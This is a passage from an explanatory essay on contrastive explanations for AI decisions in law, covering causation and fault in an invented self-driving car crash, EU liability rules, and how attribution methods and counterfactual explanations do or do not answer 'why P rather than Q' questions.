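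The invented crash shows why both replacements matter. Assume the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second on the wet road. If the software had recognised the man and applied the brakes within 0.3 seconds, the car would have stopped about 15 metres short of him. An attentive driver might have needed 1.5 seconds to react, and the car would have covered 21 of the 35 metres before braking. It would still have hit the man, but at about 17 km/h, and he would probably have survived.

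"Lawful conduct" can identify more than one foil. Suppose the manufacturer could have met its duty either by correcting the software or by warning drivers to watch for people with carts. The correction would have saved the man, but the warning might not have. Teng argues that courts should normally decide from the evidence which of these the defendant would have done. In one English case, a council had neglected poplar trees. When it did prune such trees, it cut them back further than its duty required, so the comparison was with the heavier pruning. For Teng, a rule that excludes other unlawful acts from the imagined world is an exception that needs its own justification, whereas Schaffer makes lawfulness part of the test.

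An engineer cannot choose the foil on technical grounds alone. *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* (Broadbent, 2009), which defends a contrastive account, concludes that what counts as a factual cause is partly a legal question.

A correct foil can still produce the wrong answer. Suppose the car had broken the speed limit on an empty road ten minutes before the crash. If it had lawfully kept to the limit, it would have arrived after the man had crossed, and he would be alive. Yet hardly anyone would say that the earlier speeding caused his death. Hart and Honoré discuss a similar case, which Lipton uses to argue that a cause must also make that kind of harm significantly more likely. The earlier speeding only changed when the car arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts follow a similar rule, under which a defendant is not liable for a harm that their act did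 not make more likely.

Harms with more than one sufficient cause create the opposite problem. If two people each light a fire big enough to destroy a house, the house would still have burned down if only one of them had done so. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the loss, but courts hold both liable. Suppose the car in the example also had defective brakes because of a garage's careless work. Better software would not have saved the man because the brakes would have failed, and better brakes would not have saved him because nothing applied them. The supplier and the garage can each truthfully say that lawful conduct on their part would have changed nothing.

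Schaffer's wording does not remove this difficulty if we replace one party's conduct at a time. Miller's definition, described earlier, handles it better, since the two failures together qualify as an actual cause of the death and each qualifies as a partial cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, courts usually impose no liability when two failures to act would each have been enough for the harm. Although the overlap makes it harder to connect the parties' faults with the death, we can still establish that both were careless by comparing their work with what it should have been.

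### Defects and strict liability

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove fault, and the defendant who caused the injury must pay even if they took every care. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) concludes that the defendant's explanation for their actions is then irrelevant to liability. In its example from American law, a person injured by a poorly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the company arrived at the design.

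Strict liability limits this argument. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger note in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* that some countries hold the users of motor vehicles strictly liable, so a claimant has to show only harm and causation. In such a country, the dead man's family might receive compensation without anyone examining the software, the release or the driver's attention. These would matter again if the driver's insurer tried to recover the money from the manufacturer by arguing that the car was defective.

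Calling a product defective means comparing it with what it should have been. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The foil is a safer version of the product that the manufacturer could feasibly have built, such as the same car with a thermal camera. Under EU law, the standard is instead the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market.

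It is less clear what to compare a self-driving car with. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) describe an unresolved dispute over whether such a car is defective if it causes an accident that a human would have avoided. Opponents of the human comparison want a separate standard for automated systems, because self-driving cars may greatly reduce the total number of accidents while occasionally making mistakes that people would not. The car in the example looks defective compared with an attentive human, who would probably not have killed the man, but it may look acceptable compared with other automated cars if they also have trouble with handcarts. Buiten and colleagues suggest another foil, a feasible design that would have been easier to explain.

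Morality may have its own version of strict liability. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who lets an AI agent act for her, for example by managing her correspondence, must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. But if the agent causes harm, she will presumably have to say why she gave it those limits rather than stricter ones. That question has a foil even if her answer reveals no fault.

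### Fault and reprehensibility

Fault is a failure to meet a standard. *Reprehensibility* is how badly someone behaved in failing to meet it. It affects how much people blame the wrongdoer and sometimes how much the wrongdoer must pay. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court called it perhaps the most important guide to whether an award of punitive damages (damages meant to punish, on top of compensation) is reasonable. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court listed factors for judging reprehensibility, including whether the defendant disregarded other people's safety and whether the harm came from malice or deceit or was an accident.

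Consider three versions of the manufacturer's decision to release the car:

- **An honest error.** The manufacturer tested the software carefully in poor light, but nobody thought of handcarts. Managers released the car because they knew of no reason to wait.
- **A known risk.** Tests showed that the software sometimes missed people with carts. Managers expected such accidents to be rare and did not want to miss the launch date.
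- **A deliberate choice.** Engineers had already corrected the software. Managers held the new version back so that they could sell it later as an upgrade.

In each version, the same car goes on sale on the same day, the man dies in the same way, and the car's records would be identical. The versions differ in why the managers chose this release over a safer option. In the first, they did not know that they needed a safer option. In the second, they knew that waiting would be safer but preferred to launch on time. In the third, the safer software was ready, but they chose money over using it. The honest error in the first version may not be a fault if a reasonable manufacturer would also have overlooked handcarts.

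To tell these versions apart, an investigator has to ask why the managers did X rather than Y, what options they had and what they knew about those options. The answers are in test reports, emails and meeting minutes, and even a perfect explanation of how the software came to output "trailer" would not contain them.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that when a person makes a bad decision, others ask whether it was accidental or intentional, and whether it came from wrong information or faulty reasoning, because the answers help them assign blame.

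What a person knew can even affect whether we say they caused the harm. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, someone leaves a small fire burning and an unexpected hurricane turns it into a disaster. We would not normally say that this person caused the disaster, but we would if they had read a reliable forecast of the hurricane. Lipton accepts this odd result. He suggests that when we judge whether an act made harm more likely, we take into account the later events the person foresaw. If so, the manufacturer's knowledge may affect what people say caused the crash as well as how harshly they judge the manufacturer.

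The same questions apply to the AI system. A system that compares several plans before acting may have had a safer plan available and rejected it. Finding out why is useful, but whether the system deserves blame is a separate question. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reviews the disagreement. Some philosophers say that punishing a machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Others would hold machines responsible in a limited sense because doing so could serve a social purpose. Courts assess the reprehensibility of people and companies, since no one can sue software. The system's reasons still matter as evidence. If it rejected the safer plan because engineers had tuned it to favour a smooth ride, the next question is why they did that.

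Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could misdirect blame. We blame people partly for the reasons they act on, so a system that appears to give reasons may attract blame that belongs to its developers. Blame may also fall on the people the system judges. A rejected applicant who learns what would have changed the result may seem to have had control over it, even if the change was never realistic.

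*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. The first found no effect of simple explanations on how much people blamed an AI system, its developers or its users for a harmful decision. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by citing race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. The participants were members of the public reacting to short descriptions, so a detailed explanation from an expert witness might affect a jury differently.

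### What courts need and what current methods provide

Buiten and colleagues, a legal scholar and two computer scientists, write that a court in a case like the handcart crash can hold the producer liable only if it finds a defect and establishes that the defect caused the harm. A sensor may have failed, for example, or the developers may not have trained the system for the conditions in which it operated. The court may also have to decide whether the system alerted the driver early enough to take over.

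To hold the user liable, the court must know when it was reasonable to rely on the system, whether the user could override it and what information the user had. If a doctor followed a mistaken recommendation, the court may also ask whether the mistake should have been obvious. Courts therefore need two kinds of explanation, a reconstruction of the accident and a record of the information the system and its makers gave the user beforehand.

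Almost everything on this list involves a comparison with what should have happened. The main exception is the overall failure rate of the fleet, which may be easier to obtain than an explanation of a single decision. Buiten and colleagues add that a court may not always need to know exactly what happened inside the system. It can ask instead whether the producer tested the system adequately for its environment and marketed it responsibly. They would not accept "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" as an excuse, and would require producers to show how they dealt with unpredictable behaviour.

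Failure rates can give a claimant substantial evidence. Suppose this model of car hits pedestrians three times as often per kilometre as one that meets the required standard, and that its flaws only add collisions. Then two-thirds of its collisions with pedestrians would not have happened with the better car. If we know nothing else about a particular collision, there is a 67 per cent chance that the flaws caused it, and civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Similarly, Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that in some American discrimination cases, such as employment and housing cases, statistics alone can be enough to require the decision-maker to provide an explanation.

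But a failure rate means little until someone compares it with an acceptable one, so this evidence is contrastive too. It compares groups of cases instead of explaining one. It cannot show whether the handcart crash was among the two in three, whether the supplier or the manufacturer was responsible for the flaw, or what the managers knew.

Where courts do need an explanation of the system itself, current methods may not be good enough. Fresz and colleagues worked out what properties an explanation needs in several areas of European and German law, and found that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements. The biggest problem is correctness, also known as *faithfulness*, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drove the model's output. Most methods don't guarantee faithfulness or provide good estimates of how far to trust an explanation, and no practical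 method correctly describes how a complex model behaves in general. As a stopgap, the researchers suggest applying several methods and checking whether they agree, though agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right.

One of their results seems to count against the argument from fault. They consider contrast necessary when company directors check an AI system's advice and when people receive an explanation of a decision about them. A director, for instance, must be able to tell why the system recommended one course of action rather than another. But they do not list contrast as a requirement for product safety and liability, probably because they had in mind experts who search a model for defects or try to show that it has none. Such a search can succeed without a foil. After an accident, however, a court must also decide whether the defect caused it, which requires considering what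 a sound product would have done.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

The company that built a system often controls the explanation of it. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show how much choice this gives it. They took one rejected application from an Australian credit dataset and had several programs find changes that would have led to approval. One program changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the figure for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen entries, including the applicant's sex. Each answer was technically correct, and a lender could bring any entry into the explanation by switching programs.

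A lender that discriminates could use this freedom to hide it. Some programs let the operator list the features that an explanation may mention. If the operator leaves out sex and ethnic origin, no explanation will show that they affected a decision. Goethals and colleagues warn that the makers of self-driving cars could likewise choose explanations that blame a crash on human error or outside circumstances, drawing attention away from a poor design.

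An interested party can also choose a convenient foil. The manufacturer in the example would like everyone to ask why the driver was reading rather than watching the road. It might also point out that it released the car with a printed warning rather than without one. Philosophers who hold a contrastive view of obligation would agree that, of those two options, it ought to have chosen the warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of someone who ought to take the bus rather than drive an SUV, even though cycling would be better. The manufacturer's defence fails once someone mentions the option of delaying the release.

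An opponent in court can mention a foil that the other side left out, and the law then determines which foils count. This protection is weaker when only one side can examine the system. Goethals and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which explanation method and settings they used, and that independent auditors check the results. Giving the other side access to the system and its records would also help, since they could then test their own foils.

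### The position in European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove fault.

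The directive makes this easier in two ways. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so complex that the claimant would still face excessive difficulty, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company may try to prove otherwise. The family of the man with the handcart might therefore win without learning why the car drove on rather than braking. The manufacturer would then need a contrastive explanation, to show that a non-defective car would have hit him too. According to Fresz and colleagues, the manufacturer also cannot escape liability by arguing that it could not foresee what its system would do in that situation.

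In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski argued that the proposed directive's rules on evidence would mostly help people find out whether a company had complied with technical standards, but that people in a dispute also need to understand the harmful output itself. The final text still relies on disclosure and presumptions, so the criticism still largely applies.

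The European Commission proposed a companion law on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. In certain cases, it would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

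Other rules give people a right to an explanation whether or not they sue for damages. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on people, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not mention a foil. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the article would start to apply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in other articles.

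The EU Court of Justice came closer to requiring a contrast in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the firm behind the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

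Fresz and colleagues had argued the year before that this kind of information might not be enough by itself, because it gives only a very limited account of how the system reached its decision. It also uses a different foil from the one needed to find fault. A customer who learns that a higher income would have led to approval can compare the refusal with the result she wanted. To find out whether the firm did anything wrong, she would have to compare the refusal with the result of a lawful credit check, which might also have been a refusal.

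## Why feature attribution does not answer the question

If a court asked the supplier of the self-driving car to explain the label "trailer", the supplier's engineers would probably start with a feature attribution. The software is easy to obtain, and some of it works on any model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as one of the dominant ways people interact with complex models. Yet a feature that scores highly for the fact may count just as much towards the foil, as with the crow's beak and wings. A small numerical example shows what goes wrong and how much of it an engineer can repair.

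Suppose a classifier chooses between "crow", "magpie" and "emu" using three features: feathers, black plumage and a small body. Each feature is 1 if the bird has it and 0 if not. The classifier computes a logit for each label by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The bird in our photograph has all three features, so each weight is also that feature's contribution to the logit.

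| Output | Feathers | Black plumage | Small body | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Magpie | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Emu | 3 | 1.5 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

### How the scores are computed

*Gradient times input* is the simplest of the common methods. The gradient of a logit with respect to a feature is the rate at which the logit rises as the feature increases, starting from the actual input. The method multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

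score(i) = x(i) × ∂z(P)/∂x(i)

In a linear model like this one the gradient is just the weight, so the scores for "crow" are 3, 2 and 1.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in the input, so it can make an important feature look trivial. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with a single input x and the output 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. But the curve has almost levelled off at x = 1, so gradient times input gives a score of only 0.03. *Integrated gradients* avoids this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline input, such as all zeros, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. Here the result is 0.993, the true change.

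To score the parts of a photograph, LIME divides it into patches and makes many copies, each with some of the patches smoothed over. It runs the copies through the classifier and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the patches that remain. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty limits how many patches the sum uses. The weights in the sum are the scores. For the bird classifier, LIME without the penalty would recover 3, 2 and 1 exactly, because the crow logit is already a weighted sum.

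SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It starts from the model's average output over a background dataset. It then fills in the actual features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. For feature i out of d features, the score is:

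φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. There are 2^d possible sets, so with more than about 20 features most programs estimate the scores from a sample.

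*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the output's score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i) = Σ [ a(i, j) / Σ a(i′, j) ] × R(j)

The outer sum runs over the neurons j in the layer above, and the inner sum over all the neurons i′ that feed into j. R is a neuron's share, and a(i, j) is the value of neuron i times the weight that connects it to j. In the basic version, the shares add up to the same total in every layer. The bird classifier has only one layer, so the 6 points for "crow" divide into 3, 2 and 1.

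All these calculations begin with a single number. For a classifier, Sarpong and Commey define it as the logit of one chosen class. In their example of how to report an attribution for an image classifier, they use the logit of the class that the network predicted. Some methods are meant to explain probabilities instead. But Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), point out that classifiers built with the PyTorch library usually leave out the softmax step, which turns logits into probabilities, so standard tools often explain the logit anyway.

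### What the scores for "crow" leave out

Feathers have the highest score for "crow", but they contribute just as much to "magpie" and "emu". Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a very different ranking of features.

| Contrast | Feathers | Black plumage | Small body | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow minus magpie | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Crow minus emu | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

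Plumage accounts for all of the lead "crow" has over "magpie". Body size accounts for most of the lead "crow" has over "emu", even though it came last in the ranking for "crow". A small body counts heavily against "emu", and the scores for "crow" don't measure what counts against "emu".

The crow scores alone don't determine these answers. Suppose an engineer changes the magpie weights to 1, 2 and 1. For this photograph, the magpie logit is still 4, and all three probabilities and the crow scores of 3, 2 and 1 stay the same. But crow minus magpie is now 2, 0 and 0, so feathers account for the whole difference. The two classifiers therefore have the same crow scores but need different answers to "why crow rather than magpie?".

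The same thing happens with real networks. Wang and Wang describe a network that mistook a photograph of a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, another seabird, giving "fulmar" a probability of 73 per cent and "albatross" 22 per cent. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which turns gradients into a heatmap of the picture, and the heatmaps for both labels highlighted the bird. They then blurred the areas that counted against "albatross" according to the albatross heatmap. This should have made "albatross" more likely, but its probability fell below 5 per cent.

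Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They chose photographs at random from those in which the network gave the second most likely label a probability above 10 per cent. The ordinary heatmaps for the top two labels differed mainly in intensity.

The problem is worse for language models because they have many more possible outputs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Gradient times input gave the highest score to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" have the same ending. A single set of scores mixes evidence about grammar with evidence about meaning, and the user can't separate them.

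### Changing the scores without changing the model's behaviour

The scores for one logit have another weakness, which is that they can change while every probability stays the same. Suppose we add the same quantity g(x), which may depend on the input in any way we like, to every logit. Softmax then gives:

exp(z(P) + g(x)) / Σ exp(z(k) + g(x)) = exp(z(P)) / Σ exp(z(k))

The factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the attribution for "crow" now includes the contribution of g(x).

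For example, if we subtract 3 from every feather weight, the crow scores become 0, 2 and 1, and feathers drop from first place to last. If we instead add 5 to every body-size weight, the scores become 3, 2 and 6, and body size comes first. In both cases, the classifier gives the same probabilities as before for every photograph. The contrasts don't change either, because g(x) also cancels when we subtract one logit from another.

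Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the consequences with a Grad-CAM heatmap meant to locate a football in a picture. A small addition to the network radically changed the heatmap without changing the network's output probabilities. A company could do the same to hide its use of some feature. It could also happen by accident, because two training runs might produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out.

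If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that the heatmaps made from them usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also roughly measures how typical the input is of its class. To test this, they trained networks in ways that made the measure more or less accurate, and the heatmaps became better or worse accordingly. If they are right, a heatmap for "crow" shows what makes the picture look like a typical crow. Some users want to know that, but it does not tell them why the network preferred "crow" to "magpie".

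### Explaining the probability instead

Explaining the probability of "crow" instead of its logit removes this weakness, since g(x) has no effect on probabilities. It also brings the other outputs into the calculation. The logarithm of the probability is:

log p(P) = z(P) − log Σ exp(z(k))

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, each weighted by its output's probability. Because the probabilities add up to one, we can write the gradient of z(P) as a weighted average too, and combine the two:

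∇ log p(P) = Σ p(k) × [ ∇z(P) − ∇z(k) ]

The term for P is zero, which leaves a weighted sum of the contrasts between the fact and every possible foil, where each weight is the foil's probability. The gradient of the probability itself is this sum multiplied by p(P), so it ranks the features in the same order.

For our photograph, feathers now score 0, as they should, while plumage scores about 0.24 and body size about 0.02. But the contrast with "emu" barely affects these scores, because the classifier gave "emu" a probability of only 0.4 per cent. A user who asks "why crow rather than emu?" would get the answer to the question about magpies.

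Wang and Wang prove that several gradient-based methods behave in this way, and they recommend using the blend deliberately. Among the alternatives to the actual output, "magpie" gets 97 per cent of the weight and "emu" 3 per cent. Weighting by probability is a reasonable default when nobody has named a foil. It works badly when a model is confidently wrong, because the right answer is then one of the outputs to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose the software in the car gave "trailer" 90 per cent, "parked car" 9 per cent and "pedestrian" 1 per cent. An explanation of the 90 per cent would mostly concern why the software did not output "parked car", but the investigators want to know why it did not output "pedestrian".

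The weights in the formula also hold only for small changes to the input. If we remove the small body altogether, the emu logit rises from 0.5 to 4.5 and the probability of "crow" drops from 88 to 57 per cent. LIME and SHAP switch whole features off, so when they explain a probability they can give body size far more importance than the gradient does. The mixture of foils therefore depends on the method, and users can't tell from the scores what the mixture is.

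With only two possible outputs, there is nothing to blend:

∇ log p(P) = p(Q) × [ ∇z(P) − ∇z(Q) ]

An explanation of the probability that a bank's model will refuse a loan therefore also explains why it refused rather than approved. Even the attribution for a single logit may be close enough. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) used LRP on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It compared explanations of the chosen label's logit with explanations of the difference between the two logits. Both picked out almost exactly the same words, with an agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

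The researchers suggest that, with only two labels, evidence for one already counts as evidence against the other. Training supports this because each step changes the final weights for the two labels by equal and opposite amounts. If the weights start near zero, each logit therefore ends up close to the negative of the other, which makes it about half the difference between them.

The case against attribution is therefore much weaker for yes-or-no decisions. Even then, the model's only foil may not be the one the person has in mind. The rejected applicant might want to know why the bank refused her rather than offering a smaller loan, and a model that only approves or refuses has no output for a smaller loan.

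### The comparison hidden in SHAP

SHAP scores do involve a comparison, even when they explain a single logit. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The average comes from the background dataset, so the choice of dataset can change the ranking of features. Here are the SHAP scores for the crow logit with two invented datasets.

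| Background dataset | Average values (feathers, plumage, small body) | Average crow logit | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1, 0.5, 0.8 | 4.8 | 0, 1, 0.2 |
| All kinds of animals | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.7, 1.6, 0.5 |

In each row, the average logit and the three scores add up to the crow logit of 6. With a background of birds only, feathers score zero and plumage scores highest. These scores explain why the crow logit is 6 rather than the average of 4.8. They are computed without the magpie logit, so they don't answer the magpie question, even though plumage looks like the answer. With a background of all animals, feathers score highest again.

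*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states the hidden question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the model's output and E(f(x)) is its average output. It adds that there may be no input that produces the average. In this example, no combination of the three features gives the average crow logit of 4.8.

In the terms used earlier, the individual cases in a background dataset are surrogates if the model actually processed them. They are not foils, because a foil is a different output for the same input and these cases are different inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person asking for the explanation should deliberately choose the comparison cases, rather than leave the choice as a technical setting. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) agrees that people who ask for an explanation usually have a contrasting outcome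 in mind, and calls the choice of reference cases the trickiest part.

Some newer tools make this choice explicit. *DiffCAM* (2025) lets the user pick a reference group of pictures, and its heatmap shows how the picture in question differs from that group in the way the model represents them. A user who picks magpie photographs learns how this picture differs from those, which is an O-contrast. The answer will often point to the same features as an answer to the question about the foil, but it may not, because it depends on which magpie photographs the user picked.

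### Subtracting one attribution from another

Defenders of attribution have a strong reply to all this. Several of the standard methods are *linear in the output*, which means that the attribution for a difference between two outputs equals the difference between their attributions:

attribution of [z(P) − z(Q)] = attribution of z(P) − attribution of z(Q)

The gradient of a difference is the difference between the gradients, so the gradient-times-input scores for the difference between two logits equal the scores for one logit minus the scores for the other. Averaging preserves this equality, so it also holds for integrated gradients and for SHAP's exact scores, as long as both calculations use the same baseline or background dataset. An engineer who wants to know why the model chose "crow" rather than "magpie" can run the usual software on the logit difference, or run it once for each label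 and subtract the scores.

With the birds-only background, the SHAP scores for "magpie" are 0, 0 and 0.2. Subtracting them from the scores for "crow" leaves 0, 1 and 0, so plumage again makes the whole difference. Its score is 1 rather than 2 because "crow" already leads "magpie" by 1 for the average bird in the dataset. The result explains why the lead is 2 rather than 1 by comparing this bird's plumage with the average. It therefore has the double form that Gijsbers said a complete answer needs, "P rather than Q, because C rather than D". Q comes from the logit difference and D from the background dataset.

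Subtraction also works for LRP with the basic rule given above, and Wang and Wang prove a similar result for linear rules of this kind. It works for LIME if both runs use the same altered copies and keep the same features. In practice, LIME's penalty may keep different features for the two labels, and then subtracting the scores can mislead.

The reply works only if the software shows the user signed numbers, which it often does not. Many tools process the scores to make them easier to read, and this removes information needed for the subtraction. Here is what happens to the scores for the small body, which contributes 1 to "crow" and −4 to "emu".

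| How the tool presents the scores | Crow | Emu | Crow minus emu |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their signs | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| As absolute values | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| With negative scores set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Taking absolute values of the scores makes the small body appear to favour "emu". If negative scores are set to zero instead, it still favours "crow", but by much less than it should.

Both kinds of processing are common. Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, so Wang and Wang had to remove that step before they could compare classes. Eriksson and colleagues had to remove the absolute values from another method, FullGrad, for the same reason. They acknowledge that this "heavily alters the method", and the resulting heatmaps were negative everywhere until they rescaled them.

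A popular score for text is the *gradient norm*. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, each with its own gradient. Yin and Neubig's version of the norm is the sum of these gradients' absolute values. To contrast two outputs, an engineer must subtract one output's gradients from the other's before taking the norm. Even then, the result shows how strongly a token affects the choice between the outputs, but not which one it favours.

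Lists of the most important features leave out even more information. The two highest-scoring features for both "crow" and "emu" are feathers and black plumage. Body size appears on neither list, so comparing the lists would suggest that the classifier has no reason to prefer either label.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified models such as LIME's to a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert who knows where the simplified model is reliable can use it to find contrastive answers without help, but a member of the public cannot do so from one heatmap. A second heatmap would help little, since the user would still have to work out the difference between the two.

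### From a score to a cause

Even a correct subtraction gives only each feature's share of the logit difference, whereas Lipton's difference condition requires a cause that made the difference. In the bird classifier the two coincide. Plumage has a score of 2, and if we remove the black plumage, "crow" loses its lead of 2 and ties with "magpie" at 4.

Neural networks often use features in combination. Sarpong and Commey show how this affects the scores using a model that multiplies two inputs, which we can adapt to the birds. Suppose "crow" leads "magpie" by 4 points if the bird has both black plumage and a thick bill, and the two tie otherwise. With a baseline of all zeros, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each feature a score of 2, but removing either feature would eliminate the whole lead. If the baseline bird already has black plumage, the bill gets all 4 points and the plumage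 gets none. None of these scores is a mistake, but a user would be wrong to take the 2 to mean that "crow" would keep half its lead without the plumage.

The size of a change matters too. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller in which someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If this person learns that it has three wings, they will probably assume it is a bee that has lost one, but if they learn that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. The importance of the wings depends on how many are missing, so a single score cannot describe it.

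Sarpong and Commey report that published studies have claimed that a feature "caused" a prediction, or that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution score. No standard attribution method supports such claims without strong further assumptions. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5. They argue that much of the disagreement arises because the methods use different baselines or different ways of removing a feature, and so measure different things.

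An engineer can check whether a feature made the difference by changing it and running the model again. This is more reliable than inferring its effect from its attribution score. But an altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may then be poor evidence of how it handles real pictures.

These methods also cannot choose the foil. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-point reporting checklist for attribution studies. It includes which output the researchers explained, which baseline they used, and whether they clipped the scores or took absolute values. A logit difference would count as an output, but no item covers whether the researchers had a foil in mind. For the car, someone has to decide whether to compare "trailer" with "pedestrian" or with "unknown obstacle". If the purpose is to determine fault, the choice depends on what the software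 should have recognised.

Attribution scores for a single output cannot explain why a system chose one output (the fact) rather than another (the foil) when there are more than two to choose from. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP can still show which features favoured the fact over the foil, provided the user specifies the foil and keeps the signs of the scores. Establishing that changing those features would have changed the outcome requires an experiment on the model.

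## Counterfactual explanations and how they differ

A counterfactual explanation names a change to a model's input that would have changed its output. Unlike an attribution score, it reports the result of an experiment on the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and says it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant can use this without knowing how the model works, and the bank doesn't have to reveal it. The EU Court of Justice had similar information in mind in the Austrian credit case.

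### Finding the nearest input with another output

The method starts with a model f, an actual input x and a desired output y′. It looks for a new input x′ that is as close as possible to x and produces y′. Wachter and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises x′ for missing the desired output, and the second penalises it for being far from x. In practice, the program solves for x′, increases λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, the researchers suggest:

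d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute differences also tends to favour changes to a few features, whereas adding up squares favours small changes to all of them.

Suppose a bank's model scores each loan applicant by taking 0.5 times their income minus 0.2 times their debt, both in thousands, and approves the loan if the score is at least 15. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 50 scores 20 − 10 = 10, so the bank refuses the loan. Raising her income to 50 would bring the score to 15, and so would cutting her debt to 25. Which approved application is nearest to hers depends on how we measure distance.

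| Measure of distance | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of squared changes | about 48.6 | about 46.6 |
| Total change after dividing by a MAD of 10 for income and 40 for debt | 40 | 25 |

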